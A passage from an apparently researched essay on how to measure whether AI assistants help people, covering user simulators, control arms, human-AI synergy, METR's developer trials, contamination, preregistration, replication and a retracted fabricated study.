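Results are similar in customer service. The benchmark τ-bench has a simulated customer ask an AI agent to change a flight or return an order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in a database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start and to change course without complaint when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The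 benchmark's pass-or-fail score was largely unrelated to how people rated the service.

The size of the error can depend on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks, chosen so that simulated customers succeeded half the time overall. American participants had a similar overall success rate, 45.2%. But they succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where simulated customers always failed, and only 39% of the time on those where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time. Each level of difficulty had only three tasks, and some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers picked those tasks for their bad results with simulated customers.

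The simulation also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who succeeded 39.4% of the time, than for speakers of Standard American English, who succeeded 50.6% of the time. Replacing one simulator with another changed the same agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

More favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When researchers gave the simulators profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That is probably high enough to use simulators to discard the worst of several designs before a trial. The correlation doesn't show how much any assistant helps, because people rated conversations and the study had no control arm.

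Even improved simulators could not easily replace a control arm, because a language model playing a patient knows far more medicine than most patients. Its performance without the assistant would mostly measure its own knowledge, unless researchers could give it the same gaps in knowledge as the people it represents. They would need data from real people to check that this had worked.

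## What the assistant is compared with

People in a control arm usually have some other help. A support agent without the assistant still has the help pages, a search engine, colleagues, and perhaps an older chatbot. Researchers must decide which of these to allow, and the same performance with the assistant can look like a large gain or a loss depending on what they choose.

Suppose agents with a new assistant resolve 80% of difficult tickets correctly. The table sets this against five invented alternatives.

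| Alternative | Tickets resolved correctly | Difference with the new assistant | Claim the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no help of any kind | 55% | +25 points | The assistant is better than nothing |
| Agent with search and help pages | 70% | +10 points | The assistant improves on the tools staff already have |
| Agent with last year's assistant | 78% | +2 points | The new version is better than the old one |
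| Agent with an experienced colleague | 82% | −2 points | The assistant can replace a second person |
| The assistant alone | 84% | −4 points | The agent adds something to the AI |

A vendor could honestly advertise the 25 points. But a company whose staff already have a search engine should expect 10, and one that already has last year's assistant should expect 2. The comparison with a colleague must also include the cost of the colleague's time.

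Control arms vary in practice. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that some studies give the control group only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. One expert noted that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so Copilot's benefit is relative to those earlier tools. The experts wanted researchers to say which existing tool or way of working the assistant would displace, and to agree on standard controls for common settings. These would make studies easier to compare, but would need regular updates as ordinary software gains AI features.

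### When the AI does better without the person

Let $H$ be the performance of people alone, $A$ that of the AI alone, and $C$ that of people using the AI. Researchers on human-AI collaboration distinguish two gains:

$$\text{augmentation}=C-H\qquad\qquad\text{synergy}=C-\max(H,A)$$

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of person alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On the measures used, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

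The meta-analysis describes two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so it helped them, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so together they did better than either did alone.

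Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. On both tasks, though, people were more accurate than if they had tossed a coin between their own answer and the AI's, which would give the average of the two accuracies (64% for the reviews and 77% for the birds).

Across the experiments, when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If that stays the same while models improve, the combination will probably do worse than the AI alone more often. Combining people and AI worked better for creating something, such as text or images, than for choosing between fixed options, but only 34 effect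 sizes came from creative tasks.

Part of the average shortfall may arise because the baseline is the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be an overestimate. If people and AI perform equally well, and each average has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher one will be about 0.11 standard deviations too high on average. That could explain much of a 0.23 shortfall in small studies where the two are close, but not in studies where the AI is far ahead.

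Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and among these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they found signs that small studies report larger effects. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the pattern is real.

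The average may understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers behind the 2024 result. It finds tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. These are differences between studies, so something else about the studies could explain them.

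Whether the shortfall matters depends on whether the AI could do the work alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the person alone. If a company is free to automate the work, a trial that never tests the AI alone can't show whether the person contributes anything. The AI's solo work then has to meet the same standard as people's work. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

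### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians that allows all three comparisons. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 and the usual reference sources, and the other could use only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with an interval from four points worse to eight points better. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30.

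The trial found no clear benefit from giving physicians a model that outscored them. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace them, because a written case already contains the history and test results that a physician has to collect from the patient.

Later results are more favourable to assistance. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with the usual sources, took about two minutes longer per case, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* also improved with a model, but they were compared with their own first answers, so some of the gain could have come from looking at the case again.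 These trials suggest that physicians can now benefit from a model, but give little reason to think that a physician with a model handles a written case better than the model alone.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR's first developer trial compared experts who could use AI with the same experts using their ordinary tools. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, split into pieces of about two hours or less. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

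When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which use AI in the background. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing early-2025 AI on experts who already knew the code and could search the web.

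The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for this gives METR's headline figure, a 19% slowdown.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI, checking its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work without it. Another was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes to a project) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The second case fits the data, in which the slowdown was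 larger on tasks that developers knew well. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and warn that the trial was too small to distinguish between them.

### Feeling faster

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they thought it had saved them 20%. By the trial's estimate, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 without it, but a developer with the average belief would have guessed about 149. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for predictions. The 34 economists expected AI to save 39% of the time, and the 54 machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

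The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at estimating time. Some may have mistaken lower effort for higher speed, since one said working with AI "felt like less effort". After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed.

The benefit of AI is also often exaggerated because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight changes a day. AI speeds up the old day's work by 33%, from eight hours to six, and the new day's work by 50%, from 12 hours to eight. The gain in the value of the work is between these figures, because the extra code changes are usually worth less than the ones the engineer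 would have made anyway. People who are asked how much AI speeds them up may well be thinking of the new day. This can't explain the error in the first trial, though, because the developers there were judging tasks they had chosen before the coin flip.

In early 2026, METR surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work in March 2025. The median estimate was 1.3 times the value without AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

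### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with better tools and more people. In it, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects (METR, 2026). The estimated time savings were 18% for returning developers and 4% for newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing.

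More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. One developer from the original group was torn between helping METR update its results and using AI for every task, and wrote, "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, though it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Studies may have to pay much more to recruit such developers. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards such answers as weak evidence, but they may help explain why $50 an hour was not enough.

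The developers who did join withheld some tasks from the trial. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it, because being assigned to do them without AI would be painful. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. If the developer submits only the 60, the trial will find a saving of 5%, while the true average across all 100 is 23%.

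Unfinished tasks could also make the benefit of AI look smaller than it was. If developers gave up on the longest tasks they had to do without AI, the remaining ones would look quicker than they should. Some developers reported that the finished work also differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times did not always compare equivalent work.

Parallel work makes even the time on a single task hard to define. Say a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an AI agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer spends ten minutes checking the result. If the developer waits for the agent, the task takes 60 minutes, or 20% longer. If the developer works on something else in the meantime, it takes 20 minutes of attention, or 60% less. Developers in the follow-up recorded their own times, and some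 told METR this was difficult when they switched to unrelated work while an agent was running.

TFD, who reanalysed the data, estimated how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. TFD found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones AI helped most. TFD calls this a rough illustration, and the missing tasks could lie well outside the range of those in the data. If AI really cut a task from twenty hours to two, that would be a 90% reduction in time. But the first trial showed that people's estimates of how long they would have needed without AI are unreliable.

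METR has since tried measures that don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The ratio of this estimate to the time actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven. METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In the sample checked, such work made up about 47% of one person's estimated time without AI. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once, far more than anyone else. A trial that hands out tasks one at a time may therefore miss much of what such people gain.

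A company can also use its own past as the control. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the argument. METR's list of updates up to mid-November 2026 includes no new trial comparing developers with and without AI.

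### When the control arm uses AI anyway

Trialists call it contamination when people in the control arm use the assistant or something like it. Suppose the average time without AI is $\mu$, the assistant saves $\Delta$ minutes, and a share $c$ of the control arm uses AI and saves just as much. The control arm then averages $\mu-c\Delta$ and the other arm $\mu-\Delta$, so the measured saving is

$$(\mu-c\Delta)-(\mu-\Delta)=(1-c)\,\Delta$$

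If the assistant saves three minutes but 30% of the control arm secretly uses AI, the trial will find a saving of 2.1 minutes. The required sample grows by a factor of $1/(1-c)^2$, where $c$ is the share of the control arm that uses AI, so the trial needs about twice as many people to detect the effect. If half the control arm uses AI, it needs four times as many.

The shrinkage can be larger than this, because the people who break the rules may be those who benefit most from AI. If AI saves three minutes on average but six minutes for the 30% who use it secretly, the measured saving falls to $3-0.3\times6$, or 1.2 minutes.

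Control participants are especially likely to use AI in online studies. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to summarize medical abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. If the same share of a trial's control arm used one, the trial would measure only 54% to 67% of the true effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. AI use in the control arm may be one reason, although crowd workers might also put less effort into using the assistant well.

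In screen recordings from METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found developers using AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and not using it in 16.4% of those where it was allowed. If a share $a$ of the arm with access and a share $c$ of the control arm use the assistant, the measured effect is roughly $(a-c)$ times the effect of use, so contamination of the control arm shrinks measured harm as well as measured benefit. Here $a-c$ is about 0.84 − 0.06, or 0.78. If those recordings are typical, the 19% slowdown from having permission to use AI corresponds to a slowdown of about 25% from using it.

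People in the control arm can also be affected by the assistant when colleagues in the other arm share an answer or a better way of working. This spillover is most likely in classrooms, laboratories and offices, where a trial is otherwise most realistic.

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested keeping the arms apart, blocking AI websites, lending out restricted laptops, and monitoring the control arm so that researchers can remove anyone who breaks the rules. But removing people can create a new bias. If the participants who struggle are the ones who turn to a chatbot, removing them leaves only the stronger members in the control arm, and the assistant will look less useful than it is. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the monitoring to estimate $c$.

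Another suggestion was an amnesty, in which participants can admit after the study that they used AI without losing their pay or facing other penalties. This costs almost nothing and gives a lower limit for $c$, since some people will still deny using it. Several experts thought that incentives to follow the rules would work better than surveillance alone.

### Comparing two assistants

Rewards and blocked websites don't help when people refuse to work without AI, but researchers can instead give both arms an assistant, as METR did in its 2026 pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. The pilot also gave everyone the same fixed task, which stops participants from holding back tasks they would hate to do without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes running such comparisons routinely. Researchers would prepare about 50 tasks every few months and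 have engineers attempt them with different models, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model.

A trial like this is enough for someone choosing between two assistants. To estimate the gain over having no assistant, researchers could try multiplying the results of successive trials. If people work 1.2 times as fast with an old assistant as without AI, and 1.5 times as fast with a new assistant as with the old one, they should work 1.8 times as fast with the new one as without AI. This only works if the trials use similar people and tasks. The errors also accumulate, so if each ratio has a 95% margin of error of about 20%, the product has one of nearly 30%.

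Small upgrades can also add up to a large change that is hard to detect one upgrade at a time, which one of Paskov and colleagues' experts called a "boiling frog" problem. Ten upgrades that each make people 5% faster would together make them 63% faster, but a trial of any single upgrade would need a very large sample to detect its effect. An occasional control arm without AI would show the total effect. METR is considering short experiments with high pay, which may be the most practical way to get such a control arm, because people who refuse to give up AI for half their work might still give it up for a day.

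## Preregistration and selective reporting

A trial with realistic tasks and a fair control arm can still mislead if the researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose an assistant does nothing, and its vendor measures ten outcomes, such as time per ticket, reopened tickets, customer ratings and agents' stress. Each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ does so is

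$$1-0.95^k$$

which is 40% for ten outcomes and 64% for twenty. Some of these false positives would make the assistant look harmful. The chance of at least one in its favour is $1-0.975^{10}$, or 22%. Real outcomes usually overlap, because agents who close tickets faster also close more of them per day, and this lowers the figures somewhat.

The estimate for the outcome that looks best will also be too high on average. With 50 people per arm, each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. If a study measures ten independent outcomes and the assistant affects none of them, the highest estimate will still show an average improvement of about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.31 standard deviations.

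Researchers can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the outcomes (the Bonferroni correction). With ten outcomes, each has to reach p below 0.005, which takes 70% more people for the same power. Researchers can avoid needing the extra people by naming one primary outcome in advance and judging the trial by that. Neither remedy works if the vendor mentions only the outcome that came out well, because readers don't know there is anything to correct for.

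Choosing when to stop collecting data has a similar effect. A team that tests its data after each fifth of the participants, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of getting a significant result for a useless assistant.

A researcher can bias a result without being dishonest. A researcher may notice that several veterans hardly opened the assistant, reasonably decide that they weren't really testing it, and drop them. The researcher ran only one analysis, but might have kept the veterans if the first result had looked better.

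### Choices peculiar to studies of assistants

Studies of AI assistants involve choices that most experiments don't. Researchers pick the model version and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. They decide whether to count sessions after an update, whether to exclude people who ignored the tool, and whether people or another model will grade the work. Two ways of handling an update, two exclusion rules, two grading rubrics, two stopping points and three outcomes allow 48 possible analyses.

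*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher's choices can matter when the subjects of an experiment are AI systems. The simulation tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

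Vaccaro notes that another run of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas the cost of recruiting people discourages researchers from trying every version of a human study. Trials of assistants fall in between, because repeating one with new participants is expensive but regrading 500 reports with a different model or rubric costs very little.

Trying out prompts in a pilot is legitimate, provided the main trial uses new participants and new tasks. The trial is then a fair test of the assistant with the chosen prompt. If the developers tuned the prompt on the trial's tasks, the assistant will do better in the trial than on new tasks.

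Even a sensible exclusion rule can bias the comparison between arms. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a study with one group that had no AI support and three that each had a different kind. Of the 196 people who failed at least one attention check, 130 were in the group without support. They made up more than half of that group, while under a tenth of the group with the most interactive support failed a check. The checks were instructions hidden in on-screen text, which people without AI support may not have been used to reading. If the excluded people were also less careful at the task, the people left in the group without support were unusually careful, and the AI would look less useful than it was.

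### What a useful preregistration contains

A preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, which researchers make before they see the data. *Apéritif* (Pang, Reinecke and Just, 2022) lists what the popular website AsPredicted asks for: whether researchers have already collected any data, the hypothesis, the main outcome and how they will measure it, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding people, and the sample size. Vaccaro's template for AI experiments adds the exact model version and settings, the full prompts, the model and prompt used for any automatic grading, and how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand.

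These headings help only if the answers are specific. The table gives examples for a support-desk trial.

| Decision | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Agent efficiency | Average minutes per ticket, including work on tickets that customers reopen within 14 days |
| Assistant | A leading AI model | A named, dated version with its full system prompt, and a rule for handling updates |
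| Who counts | Active users | Every agent assigned to an arm, whether or not they used the assistant |
| Grading | Expert review | Two graders who don't know the arm, using the attached rubric |
| Stopping point | As many agents as possible | 60 agents for 12 weeks, with one analysis at the end |
| Smallest effect that matters | A meaningful improvement | One minute per ticket |

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an online experiment on people creating things with a model, is a good example of preregistration. The researchers planned to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.0125, which is 0.05 divided among four tests. This required about 78 people per group, and they preregistered a target of 100 to allow for exclusions. They recruited 502 people and removed 16, including two who admitted to unauthorized use of AI. Because the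 exclusion rules were preregistered, readers can see that the researchers didn't invent them after looking at the results.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary preregistration does not make a null result more likely to be published, although it at least lets people find out that the study existed. *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 300 journals offered registered reports, but none was an HCI journal.

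### Comparing a paper with its registration

A reader should first check that the study was registered before data collection began. They should then look for every registered outcome in the paper, because a missing one may have gone badly, and check that the primary outcome hasn't changed. Replacing it with one that came out better is called outcome switching. The sample size, exclusions and analysis should also match the registration. Any outcome or analysis that wasn't registered is exploratory and needs a fresh test.

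A departure from the plan can be an improvement. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues had planned to compare proportions with a test that becomes unreliable near zero. Several of their proportions were near zero, so they used a better method and reported the change.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of whether people cooperate less with partners labelled as AI, reports that its equivalence test was not preregistered. The researchers counted effects within five tokens, out of an endowment of 100, as negligible, and their data ruled out effects larger than about four. A sceptic could suspect that they chose the five-token margin after seeing that their results would fit within it. But because they disclosed all this, readers can ignore the margin and judge whether an effect of four tokens would matter.

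Pang and colleagues cite a check of 27 psychology papers that carried a preregistration badge. All of them had departed from their plans, and only one explained why. Collins (2024), in *The preregistration halo*, describes a paper in which Protzko and colleagues reported that rigorous methods, including preregistration, made findings much easier to replicate. They stated that they had preregistered all their analyses, but critics found that the registration didn't mention the analysis behind the paper's main claim. The reviewers had apparently not checked the registration, and the journal later retracted the paper.

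### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart medicine trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, and none of the earlier ones.

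Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, researchers could have chosen that outcome afterwards and reported a success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one other explanation, that newer trials compared drugs with more effective alternatives, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed. But ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help.

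The outcomes changed as well. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks. Among trials whose primary outcome was an event such as a heart attack, stroke or death, roughly seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 after. So the change in outcomes doesn't fully explain the drop. Registration probably explains a good part of it, but nobody can tell from these trials how much.

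Vaccaro cites several comparisons from outside medicine in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of preregistration.

### Why HCI researchers rarely preregister

*HARK no more* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix, 2018) urged HCI researchers to preregister their experiments. HARKing means hypothesizing after the results are known. Suppose a trial finds no average benefit, and the researchers then notice that agents on the night shift got faster. If they write the paper as though they had predicted this, readers will think the trial confirmed a prediction, when the researchers actually found the pattern by searching the data. Preregistration lets reviewers see which prediction the researchers made before they had the results.

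Cockburn and colleagues expected preregistration to grow substantially. Pang and colleagues searched the 2,874 papers from the CHI conferences of 2018 to 2021 and found 32 (1.1%) that linked to a preregistration. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues read random samples of CHI papers and found none preregistered among 118 from 2017 and seven among 127 from 2022 (6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%). The rate may well have risen since 2022.

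Only 27 of the 127 papers tested hypotheses, so the 6% preregistration rate makes HCI look slightly worse than it is. But even if all seven preregistered papers were among those 27, about three-quarters of the 27 had no public plan.

Some HCI researchers object that preregistration doesn't suit their work. In the panel discussion that Besançon and colleagues report, Miriah Meyer argued that designers learn by changing the design as they go, and that preregistration could impose the values of experimental science on research with different aims. This is a good reason not to demand a registration from someone sketching a new interface for support agents. It applies much less once a developer claims that the interface makes agents 20% faster, since that is a prediction about a measurable outcome. The panel similarly concluded that preregistration is probably valuable for controlled experiments,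 but that its value for design studies is less clear. Other panellists added that it is "a plan, not a prison", because researchers may change course if they disclose the change.

Another objection is that preregistrations often don't constrain researchers. Pang and colleagues found that the ones at CHI varied greatly in detail and didn't always match the papers. A plan to "analyse performance with appropriate tests" permits almost any analysis. Collins cites a review which found that more than 90% of randomized trials in economics were never registered, and that only half of the rest were registered before the intervention began. I think these problems are more a reason to check registrations, which few reviewers do, than a reason not to have them.

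Preregistration also can't fix a weak measure. If a vendor preregisters minutes to closure as its primary outcome, readers will know that it didn't choose the measure after seeing the data, but the result will still leave out the extra work from reopened tickets.

### How far to discount a single finding

Two large projects published in *Nature* in April 2026 give some idea of how much to trust a single published result. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) repeated studies behind 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields such as psychology, economics and education. The replications were usually large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted equally.

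The median effect size also fell, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For a trial with two equal arms, these correlations correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.52 and 0.20. A team that planned its next trial around the larger effect would recruit 59 people per arm instead of the roughly 390 it needed, and would have only a 19% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

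A reader who knows nothing else about a published claim that an assistant makes people 20% faster might take about 8% as a rough starting estimate, with an even chance that a good replication would find no clear benefit. The discount should be smaller for a large preregistered trial and larger for a small one with a dozen outcomes. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which makes some shrinkage inevitable, and the original papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, before today's assistants. The pattern is milder in medicine, where *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* finds that very large trials tend to have less favourable results than the smaller trials that came before them.

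In the other project, Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data for each (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect to within 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% to within 0.2. Even so, 74% supported the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite.

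Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis, but another competent team might have registered a different analysis and got a different number. A trial of an assistant should therefore also report how the estimate changes under other reasonable analyses, and Kelly and colleagues require such checks in their guidelines. If the time saving is 12% under the registered analysis and between 3% and 15% under the others, it is safer to repeat that AI saves time than to repeat the 12% figure.

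### What registration does not check

In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about an AI tool supposedly given to 1,018 scientists at a large American materials company. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it.

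MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart report that the student told classmates he had faked an agreement to use the company's data. He maintained that the data were real, but Corning and 3M, the two companies that seemed to fit the description, said they had run no such experiment.

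A preregistration would not have exposed this, because anyone can register a careful plan and then invent data to match. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who knew the industry, raised the doubts because he wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. Earlier drafts also contained clues, as the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 between one draft and the next, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from over three-quarters to 57%.

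Access to the raw data would have made it easier to ask questions, and MIT's economists have since discussed examining the data behind students' papers. But raw data can also be fabricated. For a study inside a company, it is more useful to have someone independent confirm with the company that the experiment took place and that the data came from its systems. They could do this without publishing the company's name or records.

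Data access also helps honest researchers, because outsiders can find coding errors only if they can run the analysis. Kelly and colleagues cite a finding that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. In the CHI samples, the proportion of quantitative papers that shared their analysis code rose from 1% in 2017 to 10% in 2022.

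### Studies that companies keep to themselves

Developers know more than anyone else about how people use their assistants, and they decide which of their studies to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 trials with 50 people per arm, and the true effect in each is 0.2 standard deviations. About three will reach significance. If the company publishes only those three, a careful outsider who combines all the published evidence will overstate the benefit by a factor of two and a half, even if each trial was well run and accurately reported.

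Registration helps with this only if it is public from the start. Collins notes that many preregistrations stay private, so a company could register 20 trials and reveal three. Pang and colleagues mention a related trick, which is to register several plans for one study and cite whichever fits. A registry that outsiders can search prevents both, as long as the company enters every trial before it begins. Readers could then ask what happened to the other 17. Someone still has to follow up the entries, since about half of the trials in the American Economic Association's registry that were due to end between 2014 and 2019 had not been marked as completed by January 2024.

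Recording forecasts before the results are known also helps. Outside experts forecast a large time saving for METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. Without those forecasts, many people would probably have said they had expected the slowdown all along. Forecasts also make null results more interesting, since finding no clear benefit matters more when experts predicted a large one. Researchers have also collected forecasts for a trial of novices doing laboratory biology. A developer could publish a forecast before each trial, so that outsiders could see how well the company predicts the value of its own products and how many trials it has run.

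## What HCI and clinical medicine accept as enough evidence

The number of people a study needs depends on how its result will be used. A designer who wants to fix a support assistant before launch needs to find out where agents get stuck, and a handful of agents may be enough. A vendor who says that the assistant saves three minutes a ticket needs to estimate a benefit, which takes many more agents. HCI research does both kinds of work, often with samples of similar size. Clinical medicine separates the two and requires much more evidence of benefit before a company may sell a drug.

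### Looking for defects

In a usability test, researchers watch a few people use a product and note what goes wrong. If each user has the same chance $p$ of running into any given problem, the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^n$ gives the average share of problems that $n$ users will reveal. Popular advice holds that five users are enough. *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies*, a guide for practitioners, traces this advice to work in which 100 groups of five people tested an interface and found about 85% of its problems on average. By the formula, each user had about a 32% chance of running into any given problem.

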